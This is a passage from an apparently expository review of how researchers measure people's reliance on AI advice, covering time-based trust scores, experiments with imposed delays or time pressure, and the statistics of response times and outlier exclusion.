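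Very fast decisions dominate a score based on the speed of agreement. Suppose 20 physicians all accept the advice after 20 seconds, so each scores 5. If one of them instead accepts after one second, that physician scores 100 and the group's average score rises to 9.75, although the average time falls by less than a second. One physician who clicks by accident or recognizes the disease at once can therefore add as much to the group's total score as 20 physicians who each take 20 seconds.

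Averaging also hides some of the behaviour the score is meant to detect. If half of a group accepts the advice after five seconds and the other half rejects it just as quickly, their scores of 20 and −20 average to zero, close to what a group that deliberates for several minutes would score.

Prinster and colleagues also suggest that simple trust could explain why boxes made physicians faster and more accurate when the advice was correct. But they calculate simple trust from agreement and time, and agreeing with correct advice is nearly the same as making the right diagnosis. A group that is faster and more often right will therefore almost always score higher, so researchers would need another measure of trust to explain those two results.

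### Agreement that came before the advice

Quick agreement also doesn't show that physicians skipped verification, because they had already examined the X-ray before the timer started. A physician who has found a broken rib can agree in a few seconds when the AI reports one too. The dropout study by Spillner and colleagues found that people took about half as long to respond when the AI agreed with their first answer.

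Physicians in the X-ray experiment didn't record a first diagnosis, so the data don't show which ones adopted the AI's view and which already held it. Both groups get high trust scores if they answer quickly.

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose between AI advisers, cites earlier evidence that agreeing with an AI's conclusion can make people scrutinize its reasoning less. For example, a physician who has already found the broken rib may not notice that the AI drew its box around the wrong one. The diagnosis would be correct, but the physician would have failed to verify the explanation. A single score for each decision can't show whether the physician checked the diagnosis or the explanation.

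Ferrario, one of the philosophers behind the concept of simple trust, treats trust as a measurable property of reliance in a later paper, *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). For a given amount of reliance, trust is higher when people put less effort into monitoring the AI, or when they are more confident that it will succeed. This is close to the idea behind the score, but monitoring includes more than the time someone spends on a screen. Ferrario describes an imaginary lung specialist who reads the AI's documentation and asks colleagues for second opinions. A timer that starts when the advice appears would record little of that effort. The hospital also requires him to do certain checks, which take time even as his confidence in the AI grows.

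On this account, exploring an explanation lowers trust at first because it uses resources, although what people learn may justify less checking later. The typical examples could then reduce trust by definition, because they take longer to examine. The result of the X-ray experiment would be technically correct, but it wouldn't show that physicians were less willing to accept the advice. Ferrario also notes that researchers have yet to test this quantitative view of trust systematically.

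### Behaviour that ratings miss

The best argument for the score is that people's behaviour can change without their noticing, so asking for their opinions can miss the change. Physicians in the X-ray experiment rated how useful the advice was and how confident they were in their diagnoses. Neither rating differed significantly between the two kinds of explanation (adjusted p = 0.37 and 0.90), although with boxes the physicians were faster and, when the advice was correct, more accurate.

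Other studies have also found that trust ratings only partly predict reliance. In the fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues, people who said they trusted the AI more also followed it more often, but the correlation was moderate (r = 0.425). Stated trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the AI and about 7% of the variation in how often they used its explanations.

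People can report less trust in advice that they follow more often. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* compared AI advice with the Centor score, a rule clinicians use to estimate how likely a sore throat is to be strep. Clinicians reported less trust in the diagnostic advice from two versions of the AI than in the Centor score, but they were more likely to agree with AI advice than with the score. The researchers suggest that the AI influenced people who consciously thought they didn't trust it. They also note that major medical organizations endorse the Centor score, which may have raised its trust ratings.

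These findings support recording what people do, but they don't justify dividing agreement by time. In the X-ray experiment, the researchers analysed accuracy and time separately and found an effect of the boxes on both.

The score does have one advantage over reporting only an overall agreement rate and an average time. Suppose half the people in each of two groups accept the advice. In the first group, acceptances take 10 seconds and rejections take 30. In the second, acceptances take 30 seconds and rejections take 10. Both groups have 50% agreement and an average time of 20 seconds, but their scores are 3.3 and −3.3 because the first group was quicker to accept and the second was quicker to reject. Reporting separate times for acceptances and rejections would reveal the same difference and show readers where it came from.

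### Making the measure sounder

Researchers who want to measure reliance without verification should report agreement and time separately, for correct and incorrect advice. If boxes increase agreement with incorrect advice, that is evidence of overreliance, whatever the response times are. If they only shorten response times, the display may just be easier to read. Readers can't recover agreement and time from a published average score, but they can calculate a combined score from the individual decisions.

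A combined score also needs a correction for viewing time, such as a baseline from a separate group that answers a simple question about each display. In the calculation above, subtracting four seconds from the typical-example group's time makes the two displays equal, but subtracting six gives that group a score of 4.3 and makes typical examples look more trusted than boxes. Because the result depends on the size of the correction, it would be sensible to show it for several plausible corrections.

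A two-step workflow would identify physicians who already agreed with the AI, but the experiment's X-ray viewer offered a less intrusive option. Prinster and colleagues recorded how long each physician used the viewer for each case and included this time in their analysis as a measure of engagement. Dividing it into time before and after the advice appeared would show who went back to the X-ray and for how long. This could miss physicians who compared a box with the image beside the advice without reopening the viewer. But a physician who reopens it after reading "pneumonia" is probably verifying the diagnosis, which a 20-second response time alone cannot show.

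## Slowing people down or hurrying them as a test

Researchers can learn more about how response time affects reliance by changing it than by recording it. If they randomly assign who has to wait, the groups should be equally careful and skilled on average. Any difference in overreliance that is too large to be chance must then come from the wait or from something that came with it.

Suppose half of a group are careful people who take 20 seconds per case and accept 20% of wrong advice, while the other half are hasty people who take 8 seconds and accept 60%. Slower decisions are then associated with less overreliance. Researchers could test whether slowness is the cause by making everyone spend 20 seconds on each case. If having more time makes people check the advice, the hasty people's overreliance should fall towards 20%. If they still decide after 8 seconds and wait for the other 12, it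 stays at 60%.

An imposed wait should also leave people at least as willing to follow correct advice as they would be without the wait. If they follow less of both correct and incorrect advice, the wait may only have made them more reluctant to listen.

Experimenters have added time at different points, and each choice changes something besides time.

| Source of the extra time | What the person can do with it | What else may change |
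|---|---|---|
| A wait before the advice | Form an answer of their own | They may become attached to that answer |
| A wait after the advice | Compare the advice with the case | They already know the AI's answer while they think |
| A slow system | Form an answer, or look away | They may judge the AI by its speed |

### A wait before the advice

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied cognitive forcing to AI advice. Doctors already used it in the form of checklists and diagnostic time-outs. The researchers showed 199 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk pictures of meals and asked them to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and a low-carbohydrate replacement for it. A simulated AI suggested both and estimated how much each swap would cut carbohydrates and change the flavour. It misidentified the main ingredient on a quarter of the questions.

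The researchers compared two ordinary designs, which showed the advice and its explanation immediately, with three forcing designs. In the first, participants saw the message "AI is processing the image" for 30 seconds before the advice appeared. In the second, they answered before seeing the advice and could then revise. In the third, they saw the advice only if they clicked for it. The table gives the results for picking the right ingredient to remove.

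| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced overreliance by 16 points (p = 0.003), but people who used them still did much worse on these questions than people with no AI. For the whole decision, including the replacement, overreliance fell from 30% to 26%, but the difference was not significant.

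The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of waiting, although it is often cited as evidence for making people wait. The 16 points are an average over all three designs, which did not differ significantly. The designs may not have worked equally well, since each participant saw only three wrong suggestions per design. If they did, waiting is unlikely to explain the benefit, because in the design where participants click for advice, they can do so in the first second. The message also attributed the delay to the machine, so participants were waiting for what looked like a slow system.

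Accuracy over all questions hardly changed, which suggests that the forcing designs had a cost when the AI was right. If x is the share of correct choices when the AI was right, then for the ordinary designs

0.56 = 0.75x + 0.25 × 0.08

which makes x about 72%. The same calculation for the forcing designs gives about 67%. In 100 questions, the forcing designs would therefore add about five correct choices where the AI was wrong and remove about four where it was right. These are rough figures from rounded averages. Part of the loss may also come from people who never clicked to see good advice, which is different from seeing it and rejecting it.

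### Waiting or committing to an answer

A person who has to answer before seeing the AI's advice spends extra time on the case, but also commits to a position. Commitment may reduce reliance even without extra time, since the veterinary radiologists who answered first in the study by Fogliato and colleagues were no slower overall but followed the AI a little less often.

To separate the two causes, researchers could run four groups. One would see the advice at once, one would wait for it, one would answer before seeing it, and one would answer and then wait for it. The wait should last as long as people in the answer-first group take to give their first answer. If 20 seconds of waiting reduced overreliance as much as 20 seconds spent on a first answer, time to think would be enough to explain the reduction. If only the groups that answered first improved, the benefit would come from giving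 a first answer.

Even a wait with nothing to do can lead some people to form an answer. Buçinca and colleagues expected participants to come up with a hypothesis during the 30-second wait and then test it against the explanation. Researchers could ask a random subset, just before the advice appears, whether they already have an answer. They should ask only on a few late trials, because the question may prompt people to form one.

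### More time with the advice on the screen

People who see the AI's answer first may use it as an anchor, a starting point from which they adjust too little. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) reasoned in *Deciding Fast and Slow* that adjusting takes time, so people with more time should move further from a wrong answer. They asked 47 people to predict whether students would pass a class, with an AI's prediction in view throughout. Each person had 10 seconds per case in one block of trials and 15, 20 and 25 seconds in the others, with the blocks in random order, and nobody could move on early.

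The researchers had told participants that the AI was 85% accurate. In eight of the 36 test cases, they reversed a correct prediction of medium difficulty to create an error that a trained participant should be able to spot. People rejected these planted errors 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. The fitted increase was about one percentage point per second (95% interval 0.1 to 1.8).

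This is good evidence that time can matter, but the experiment had no group that worked at its own pace. The result may show only that 10 seconds is too short to check a student's record, in which case it is weak evidence about the effect of making people wait after they have finished. Asked how often they had used all the available time, 15 participants said frequently, 24 occasionally, and 8 rarely or never.

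The results for the other 28 cases are less encouraging. The AI was right on 21 of all 36 cases, so it must have made seven genuine errors among these 28. People disagreed with it on only about 10% of them, or roughly three cases each, whatever the time limit. Even if all those disagreements were on genuine errors, people would still have accepted about four of the seven. More time seems to have helped with errors that people knew enough to recognise, which the researchers had planted for that purpose.

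The second experiment, with 479 people, tested a policy of giving people more time when the AI was unsure. Participants also saw three facts about each student that the AI lacked, so they had a chance to correct it. The table covers cases where the AI was unsure and wrong.

| Group | Time for these cases | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 25 s | 61.8% |
| AI, same time for every case | 17.5 s | 36.4% |
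| AI, time chosen at random | 10 or 25 s | 36.2% |
| AI, more time when it was unsure | 25 s | 37.5% |
| The same, and told that its confidence was low | 25 s | 43.8% |

If each extra second added one percentage point of accuracy, the 7.5 extra seconds in the fourth row should have raised accuracy by 7 or 8 points over the second row, but it rose by 1.1. Accuracy clearly improved only when participants also learned that the AI was unsure. No group received that information without the change in timing, so the experiment doesn't show whether the extra time contributed to that improvement.

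The policy also gave people just 10 seconds when the AI was confident, which Rastogi and colleagues expected would make them agree with it more often. They agreed in 84% of those cases, compared with about 88% in the groups with constant or random times. The researchers suggest that these participants had come to distrust the AI, perhaps because they had a long time to study only its weakest predictions. Across all cases, the four groups with AI help were between 61% and 62% accurate.

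### Hurrying people

The reverse test is to hurry people. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, people prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens by applying a list of rules to their symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time. People counted as overrelying on the AI when they gave its answer and that answer was inferior or wrong.

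In the first experiment, 159 people worked in four five-minute blocks, with timers on the screen in every other block. Time pressure did not significantly increase overreliance when the advice was shown from the start (p = 0.13). But people who had worked with timers stayed fast after the timers disappeared, so their blocks without timers were not a clean comparison. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment in which each of 316 people worked for 20 minutes either with timers or without them. One timer counted down the whole session, and another showed a recommended limit of 60 seconds per puzzle.

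| | Time per puzzle, no timers → timers | Accuracy | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 86 → 44 s | 66% → 51% | – |
| Advice from the start | 76 → 41 s | 77% → 74% | 41% → 59% |
| Own answer first | 79 → 55 s | 79% → 76% | 36% → 44% |

Time pressure raised overreliance by 18 points when the advice was there from the start (p = 0.008). This is some of the strongest evidence that time affects reliance, because the researchers assigned the pressure and the puzzles contained everything needed to check the advice. But some of the increase may have been sensible, since an inferior medicine still earned half credit and a hurried person might reasonably accept it and move on.

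Extra time wouldn't necessarily reduce overreliance by a similar amount. In the drift-diffusion model, a deadline brings the thresholds closer together, so people decide on less evidence. A compulsory wait may not move the thresholds, because someone can reach one after 8 seconds and then wait for the remaining time to pass. Hurrying people who need more time should therefore harm their decisions more than a wait helps people who have already decided.

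The effect of hurrying also depends on when people are hurried. The same paper summarises an experiment by Cao and colleagues in which people answered before seeing the AI's advice. Less time for the first answer did not consistently make people rely on the AI more, and less time to reconsider usually made them rely on it less. One explanation is that hurried people keep whichever answer they already have. That is often the AI's answer when the advice comes with the case, and their own when they answer first. A hurried person might then check little in either workflow, but would seem to rely on the AI too much in the first and too little in the second.

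The experiment also illustrates why an observed link between time and reliance is weaker evidence than the effect of assigned time pressure. The researchers report that people who overrelied more were quicker on average, with a correlation of −0.04 (p = 0.0008) under time pressure. In a group of 138 people, a correlation of −0.04 would have a p-value of about 0.64, and a correlation with p = 0.0008 would be about −0.28. The published figure may be a regression slope, but the effect of assigned pressure doesn't depend on it.

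### When the system is slow

A slow system gives people time before they see its advice, but its speed may also change what they think of the advice. In early work, Park, Barber and colleagues (2019) argued in *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users’ Assessments of the Algorithm’s Accuracy* that a system that helps with decisions such as parole might be better if it responded more slowly. Park's later thesis, *Re-examining the role of time in human-algorithm interaction* (2020), described online and in-person experiments with simple visual recognition tasks. When the algorithm was slower, people followed good algorithms more and bad ones somewhat less, as one would expect if waiting improved discernment. In interviews, participants said they had often used the wait to think about the task and to compare their own estimation method with the algorithm's.

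By contrast, another experiment, *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, 2020), found that people trusted an algorithm less when it was slow. According to the summary in *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026), the reasoning is that people assume prediction is easy for an algorithm, so they give it no credit for extra effort. A slow system could therefore reduce overreliance just because people trust it less, in which case they would also reject more good advice.

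In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) had 240 people complete writing and advice tasks with GPT-4o. The first word of each reply appeared after 2, 9 or 20 seconds, and the rest followed at the same pace for everyone.

| Delay before the first word | Thoughtfulness (out of 7) | Noticed a delay |
|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 5.76 | 27% |
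| 9 s | 6.09 | 66% |
| 20 s | 6.11 | 82% |

People rated the replies as less thoughtful after a 2-second delay than after either longer delay, although the same model wrote them all. They also rated the replies as more useful after 9 seconds than after 2. The delay made no significant difference to how often people sent prompts, copied text or started a new chat, or to their ratings of trust or mental effort.

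The participants' comments make it doubtful that they used the delay to think. Of the 140 people who noticed the delay, 43 took it as a sign that the AI was deliberating, and only 5 described using the time themselves, for instance to plan the next question. The participants in Park's interviews had more to do while they waited, since they could work on their own estimate of the same picture. Tan and colleagues didn't test whether people followed right or wrong advice, but a delay could increase overreliance if it makes an answer seem more thoughtful without making the reader think harder.

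Evidence from everyday use suggests that people may give this extra credit only for certain kinds of delay. Chen and colleagues studied compar:IA, a French government website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Heavy traffic sometimes slowed the models regardless of the question. In 324,029 conversations, slower answers had no detectable advantage in the votes, and the estimates rule out a gain of more than about 1.4 points for a doubling of the wait. But each doubling made visitors about 1.3 points less likely to ask a second question. A follow-up question is one way to check an answer, so a slow system might discourage some checking.

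The way the text appeared mattered far more. The site sometimes answered a repeated question with a stored reply, which appeared all at once instead of gradually as the model wrote it. The same 265 texts won 57% of their decisive votes when they appeared gradually and 29% when they appeared at once, and voters more often called the instant versions superficial or incorrect. In the school experiment by Marusich and colleagues, explanations appeared word by word. If gradual text seems more credible, the display may have caused some of the extra reliance on neutral explanations. Tests of a delay should therefore use the same display in every group.

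### The price of a pause

A 30-second wait per case adds at most 50 minutes over 100 cases, and less if people use it for thinking they would have done anyway. Suppose the wait works as well as the average forcing design in the meal experiment, and the AI is wrong in 25 of the 100 cases. People would then follow about four fewer of the AI's errors, with up to 12.5 minutes added for each error avoided. They would also miss out on some good advice.

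Answering first also slows people down when they are in a hurry. At the average speeds in the alien experiment, someone under time pressure would finish about 29 puzzles in 20 minutes with advice from the start, and 22 if they gave their own answer first. Multiplying by average accuracy gives roughly 22 points and 17 points. If mistakes do little harm, the faster workflow is better, even though people overrely on the AI more. An emergency department, where one accepted error can outweigh many quick successes, might reasonably choose the slower one.

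People may also resist designs that help them catch the AI's errors. Buçinca and colleagues found that participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the ordinary ones, at 2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale. Across designs, people caught fewer of the AI's errors when they liked and trusted the system more. The benefits were also uneven. When the AI's advice was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct decisions from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy effortful thinking, and from 3% to 6% among the rest, though the smaller increase could be chance. Both groups got much better at the easier part of the task, picking the ingredient to remove.

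More recent work doesn't show that interventions reliably improve reliance. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, which covers many kinds of intervention besides delays, seven studies found a positive effect on appropriate reliance, five found a negative effect, and six found no explicit effect.

One response is to slow people down only when they seem likely to overrely. Srinivasan and Thomason (2025), in *Adjust for Trust*, asked people to rate their trust in an AI after each of 30 decisions. Doctors accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. Forced pauses reduced overreliance but not underreliance. If pauses only made people weigh the advice better, they should have reduced both. They may instead make people more willing to keep their own answer, or give them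 time to find a reason to reject the advice but not the knowledge they need to see why it is right.

Showing a supporting explanation when trust was low reduced underreliance, which suggests that distrustful people needed reasons more than time. These measures are hard to time outside an experiment, however. Srinivasan and Thomason could not accurately estimate trust from how people interacted with the AI, so a working system might have to keep asking people how much they trust it.

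Past overreliance may be a more practical guide. In both alien experiments, people who overrelied in the first half of the session tended to overrely in the second half too. An exploratory analysis covered people under time pressure who received a random mix of assistance. On hard puzzles, the half who overrelied more were 55% accurate when they had advice from the start and 70% accurate when they answered before seeing it. The other half were about equally accurate either way and usually faster with advice from the start, so making everyone answer first would have slowed them down for little benefit.

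The same four researchers later studied this kind of tailoring in *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2025). They found signs that people learn different ways of using an AI depending on the help they received earlier. In related work by Buçinca and Gajos, described by Harvard's engineering school, a learning algorithm chose the form of help, and in many cases the person and the AI together did better than either alone. But if earlier help shapes later habits, a pause that works on the first day may have a different effect after a month, and a 20-minute experiment can't detect that change.

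## Analysing and reporting response times

Response times have a long right tail. Nobody can answer in less than zero seconds, but anyone can stop to answer the door, so a few times are far longer than the rest. Suppose one participant takes these times, in seconds, over ten cases:

4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 12, 15, 120

The mean is 19.6 seconds, which is longer than nine of the ten times. The median, halfway between the fifth and sixth times, is 8.5. The geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of all ten times, is 10.3. The table shows what happens if the last time is 20 seconds instead.

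| | Last time 120 s | Last time 20 s |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 19.6 s | 9.6 s |
| Median | 8.5 s | 8.5 s |
| Geometric mean | 10.3 s | 8.6 s |

The 120-second response time doubles the mean, raises the geometric mean by a fifth and does not change the median. The total workload is the mean multiplied by the number of cases, so someone planning staff hours needs the mean, provided the 120 seconds were spent on the case. The median and the geometric mean better describe a typical decision.

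The median has drawbacks when researchers compare conditions. In *Another Warning about Median Reaction Time*, Miller (2023) disagreed with Rousselet and Wilcox's recommendation to summarize each person's times with the median. In Miller's simulations, tests on medians generally had less power to detect a real effect than tests on means. With skewed data, the median of a small sample also tends to be too high, and the error grows as the number of trials shrinks. This matters in AI studies because the AI is usually right more often than it is wrong, which leaves fewer wrong-advice trials. Suppose times follow an exponential distribution, a simple skewed curve, with a true median of 6.9 seconds whether the AI is right or wrong. The median of 15 right-advice trials will average 7.3 seconds, and the median of 5 wrong-advice trials will average 7.8. People would seem to slow down for wrong advice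 when they don't. A statistical correction can remove this bias, but it reduces power further.

### Logarithms and multipliers

Spiliopoulos and Ortmann note that a common solution is to analyse the logarithm of each time. On a log scale, the step from 5 to 10 seconds is as large as the step from 60 to 120, so very long times have less influence. Averaging the logarithms and converting back gives the geometric mean.

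The analysis also has to allow for the fact that each person gives many answers. Twenty slow answers from one slow reader are not twenty independent pieces of evidence that an explanation slows people down. A mixed-effects model deals with this by including a term for each person and each case:

log(time) = baseline + effect of explanation + person + case + remainder

The person term is how much slower or faster than average someone is across all cases, and the case term is how much slower or faster than average people are on a given case.

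To read an effect b from such a model, raise e to the power b, which turns it into a multiplier. In the dropout study by Spillner and colleagues, b was 1.381 for text explanations. Since e^1.381 is about 4, people took four times as long with the text. Effects that add up on the log scale multiply in seconds. The model's baseline of 4.0 seconds is for someone who sees no explanation, disagrees with the AI and took one second over their first answer. If the first answer took ten seconds, the model multiplies the baseline by 1.71, which gives these predictions:

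- no explanation, AI disagrees: 4.0 × 1.71 = 6.9 seconds
- text, AI disagrees: 6.9 × 3.98 = 28 seconds
- text, AI agrees: 28 × 0.54 = 15 seconds

The coefficient for the first answer's time was 0.234, and Spillner and colleagues write that the second time increases by 26% for every doubling of the first. But 26% is the increase when the first answer takes 2.7 times as long, as with their figure for switching. A doubling gives 2^0.234 = 1.18, an increase of 18%.

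Whether a pattern exists can also depend on the scale used. In this invented example, an explanation adds ten seconds of reading to every case.

| | No explanation | Explanation | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 10 s | 20 s | 10 s | 2.0 |
| AI wrong | 20 s | 30 s | 10 s | 1.5 |

The explanation slows people by the same number of seconds whether the AI is right or wrong, but on the log scale it seems to slow them more when the AI is right. Researchers who claim that an explanation makes people more careful with wrong advice should therefore check that the result holds on both scales, or say why one suits the task. Reading tends to add time rather than multiply it, so seconds may be the better scale for long texts.

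### Deciding which times to exclude

Most researchers also drop some very long times because they assume the participant was probably interrupted. Marusich and colleagues dropped any trial with a time more than three standard deviations above that participant's mean, which removed 145 of 6,400 trials (2.3%). Kayser and colleagues dropped the 5.1% of cases that took more than two minutes.

The first rule adapts to each person's pace, but a long pause raises both the mean and the standard deviation, which raises the limit that should exclude it. In the list of ten times above, the standard deviation is 35.4 seconds, so the limit is 19.6 + 3 × 35.4 = 126 seconds, and the 120-second response stays in. Berger and Kiefer (2021), in *Comparison of Different Response Time Outlier Exclusion Methods*, point out that this rule can't exclude anything unless there are more than ten trials.

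With 20 trials per person, as in the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, the rule can exclude one long pause but never two equally long ones. If k of n trials are equally long pauses, the furthest they can lie above the mean, in standard deviations, is

√[(n − k)(n − 1) / (nk)]

The pauses reach this distance only if all the other times are identical, since any variation among those would increase the standard deviation. For 20 trials, the formula gives 4.25 for one pause and 2.92 for two. Two pauses therefore stay below the limit of 3 whether they last a minute or an hour. The next table shows the effect for someone who otherwise takes 10 seconds per case.

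| Pauses among 20 trials | Limit for exclusion | Mean after applying the rule |
|---|---|---|
| One of 300 s | 219 s | 10 s |
| Two of 300 s | 307 s | 39 s |

A two-minute ceiling would remove the pauses in both rows, but it would also remove slow decisions made without interruption. A clinician can spend more than two minutes on a hard X-ray, and an explanation may make this more common. Suppose 97 of 100 decisions made without an explanation average 36 seconds and the other 3 average 180 seconds. With an explanation, 93 average 42 seconds and 7 average 180 seconds. The full means are 40.3 and 51.7 seconds, so the explanation adds about 11 seconds. After the ceiling removes the slowest decisions, it seems to add only 6.

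Researchers can check whether an exclusion rule is removing response times that the explanation affected by reporting how many trials they excluded from each group. Interruptions such as doorbells and phone calls should be about equally common in every group. If a rule removes 3% of trials from one group and 7% from another, some of the excluded times are probably an effect of the explanation.

Simulations offer some guidance on which exclusion rule to choose. Berger and Kiefer created 505,000 pairs of samples, replaced up to 10% of the response times with outliers, and applied ten exclusion methods. They then compared how often a test found a significant difference after exclusion and in the clean data.

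| Method | Average change in share of significant tests |
|---|---|
| No exclusion | −21 points |
| More than 3 standard deviations from the mean | −5 points |
| More than 2 standard deviations from the mean | +3 points |
| Tukey's rule, based on the middle half of the data | +11 points |
| More than 2.5 median absolute deviations from the median | +16 points |

A negative figure means that tests missed real differences. The positive figures for the last two methods include many false positives, and Berger and Kiefer advise against both methods. However, their simulated responses averaged about 0.6 seconds, with a fairly regular tail. Decisions that take 20 seconds vary for many more reasons, so this ranking may not apply to them.

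Even a cautious exclusion rule can distort the size of an effect. Miller (1991), in *Reaction Time Analysis with Outlier Exclusion*, found that when response times are skewed, excluding those beyond two to three standard deviations makes the mean too low, by an amount that depends on the number of trials. This is another reason for caution when each person has many trials with right advice and few with wrong advice.

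Calculating the limit separately for each group makes false positives more common. Karch (2024) showed in *Outliers May Not Be Automatically Removed* that if one group really is slower, a shared limit mostly removes high values from that group and low values from the faster one, which usually makes the difference look smaller. In one simulation with bell-shaped data and a limit of two standard deviations, the estimated difference was 18% too small, and the 95% confidence interval contained the true value only 56% of the time. When the data are skewed and one group varies more than the other, a shared limit can also create a difference between groups with equal means. This could matter for the experiment on persuasive narratives, where times varied much more in some groups than in others. Karch recommends using statistical methods that are less sensitive to extreme values, instead of deleting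 values because they are extreme.

Having many outlier rules to choose from can increase false positives. Vankov (2023), in *The hazards of dealing with response time outliers*, found 25 ways of handling outliers in 35 papers on a single psychological effect, and none of the papers justified its choice. In Vankov's simulations, researchers who tried three methods and reported whichever gave a significant result doubled their rate of false positives, and those who tried six tripled it. Collecting more data did not prevent this. Readers also often can't tell how the data were processed. Loenneker, Buchanan and colleagues (2024), in *We don't know what you did last summer*, reviewed 55 articles on another well-known effect. Only 21 gave the number of excluded data points, and only 5 gave the order of the processing steps.

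The order of exclusion rules matters because a very long response time affects any rule that uses the mean. *How pre-processing decisions affect the reliability and validity of the approach–avoidance task* recommends reasonable fixed limits for this reason. For a study of AI advice, a sensible plan would be to choose a high upper limit from pilot data, apply it first, and report the results with and without the excluded trials. The browser can also record when a participant switches to another tab, which is better evidence of an interruption than a long response time alone.

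### Errors in the clock

Hardware, software and network delays add errors to recorded times. These errors are usually small compared with decision times in AI studies. If someone's times vary from case to case with a standard deviation of 5 seconds, random timing errors of 50 milliseconds raise that standard deviation to 5.0002 seconds.

A constant timing error is harmless when researchers compare groups. Spiliopoulos and Ortmann describe a test that compared z-Tree, a program many economists use for experiments, with sensors that detected changes on the screen. Times from z-Tree were half a second longer on average, but comparisons between treatments led to the same conclusions. But half a second could matter if researchers count every response under two seconds as careless.

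Timing errors are serious when they differ between groups. If heat maps take a second longer to load than text and the clock starts when the server sends the page, the heat-map group will look a second slower. Starting the clock in the participant's browser once the image is visible avoids this.

### Reporting speed with accuracy

People can usually answer faster if they accept more mistakes. Because of this speed-accuracy trade-off, response times are hard to interpret without the accuracy that went with them. Suppose people are 75% accurate in 30 seconds with one display and 70% accurate in 20 seconds with another. The second display might be better, or people might have traded accuracy for speed when using it. A researcher could find out by giving people 20 seconds with the first display. If they are 70% accurate, the displays are equally good at that speed, but if they are only 60% accurate,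 the second display is better.

Spiliopoulos and Ortmann distinguish accuracy from performance, which also counts how serious each mistake is. Dividing accuracy by time gives the number of correct decisions per minute, a measure that suits only work where no mistake is serious.

Overall accuracy isn't enough either, because it can hide a change in how people treat the AI's mistakes. The next table describes an invented study of an AI that is right 80% of the time.

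| | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Time, AI right | 20 s | 16 s |
| Time, AI wrong | 24 s | 16 s |
| Followed right advice | 85% | 95% |
| Followed wrong advice | 50% | 80% |
| Average time | 20.8 s | 16 s |
| Overall accuracy | 78% | 80% |
| Discernment | 35 points | 15 points |

The separate figures show that, with the explanation, people followed many more of the AI's mistakes and no longer slowed down when it was wrong. The average time and overall accuracy alone would make the explanation look like an improvement, because people were faster and slightly more accurate.

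Researchers can safely split response times by whether the AI was right, or by whether it agreed with a first answer given before any explanation, because the explanation can't change either. Splitting by the final answer is riskier. If an explanation persuades hesitant people to accept the AI's advice, their slow responses count as acceptances instead of rejections, and the average time for acceptances rises even if nobody takes longer.

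### Adjusting for response time

The same problem arises when researchers adjust for response time by estimating the effect of an explanation among people who took equally long. This comparison is not fair because the explanation affected how long people took.

Suppose half of a group of radiologists are careful and half are hasty. The careful ones are right 70% of the time and the hasty ones 50%. An explanation adds 30 seconds of reading and doesn't affect accuracy.

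| | Time without explanation | Time with explanation | Accuracy in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 60 s | 90 s | 70% |
| Hasty | 30 s | 60 s | 50% |

Comparing radiologists who took 60 seconds means comparing careful ones without the explanation to hasty ones with it. Adjusting for time therefore makes the explanation seem to lower accuracy by 20 points, although its true effect is zero. Random assignment makes the full groups comparable, but not the subsets of people with equal response times.

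The radiology experiment by Spitzer and colleagues shows how much an adjustment can change a result. They randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 cases, for a total of 2,020 assessments. Each case had a short description and one or two scans, and the radiologists typed their diagnosis instead of picking from a list. One group had no AI help. The others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats: a standard answer with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or a step-by-step explanation of one diagnosis.

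The table compares each group's accuracy with that of the group without AI, before and after adjusting for decision time, the length of the AI's text and the length of the radiologist's answer.

| Format | Average length | Difference | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard answer | 63 words | +5.0 points | +2.1 points |
| Five diagnoses | 209 words | +2.5 points | −4.8 points |
| Step by step | 189 words | +12.2 points | +4.6 points |

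The 12.2-point gain estimates how much more accurate radiologists like these would be if they received GPT-4's step-by-step output. It includes any benefit of spending longer on the case and any effect of the quality of the diagnoses, which also differed between formats. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it explained step by step and in 75% when it gave the standard answer. When it gave five diagnoses, the first was right in 65%. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where the three formats were equally right or wrong, the step-by-step format had no significant advantage, though this excluded the cases where the formats could differ most.

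Radiologists followed 30% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when they saw step-by-step explanations, 63% to 80% when they saw the list of five diagnoses, and 25% to 31% when they saw the standard short answer. The researchers think the step-by-step format helped radiologists to recognise the AI's mistakes. It may have helped compared with the list, but it doesn't seem to have made them better at rejecting mistakes than the short answer did.

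The 4.6 points are meant to estimate only how much the format would help if it changed neither the time radiologists took nor the amount of text they read and wrote. To estimate that, the analysis would have to account for everything else that makes a radiologist both slow and accurate, such as carefulness. A more basic problem is that the analysis may be unable to separate the effect of text length from the effect of format. The main analysis used one average accuracy figure per radiologist, and everyone in a group read the same 20 texts. If the adjusted analysis was built the same way, the average text length was identical for everyone in a group, so more data would not solve the problem.

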